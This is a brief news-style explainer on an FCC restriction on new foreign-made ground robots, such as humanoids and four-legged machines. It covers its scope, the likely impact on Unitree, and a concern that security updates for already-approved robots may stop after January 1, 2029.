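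The measure covers humanoids, four-legged robots and other autonomous machines that move on the ground. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, says a robot counts as foreign if it doesn't qualify as a domestic product under the government's Buy American rules. The text applies to every foreign country unless the Department of War approves a device, although headlines described a ban on Chinese robots. The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out* says the FCC will probably exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, and that the ban is likely to affect Unitree, which has just under a fifth of the world market for humanoids.

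According to an FCC fact sheet, shops can still sell models that already have approval, and owners can keep the robots they have. The restriction could prevent a foreign government from gaining control of many new American robots through their makers. It doesn't affect the G1s already in use or require an American robot to have separate keys, a safe state or an override.

The FCC's restrictions on new foreign robots could make existing robots less secure. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes the FCC as allowing software updates for approved robots "at least until January 1, 2029". If the FCC does not extend that date, owners could be left with working robots whose makers are no longer allowed to fix their flaws.
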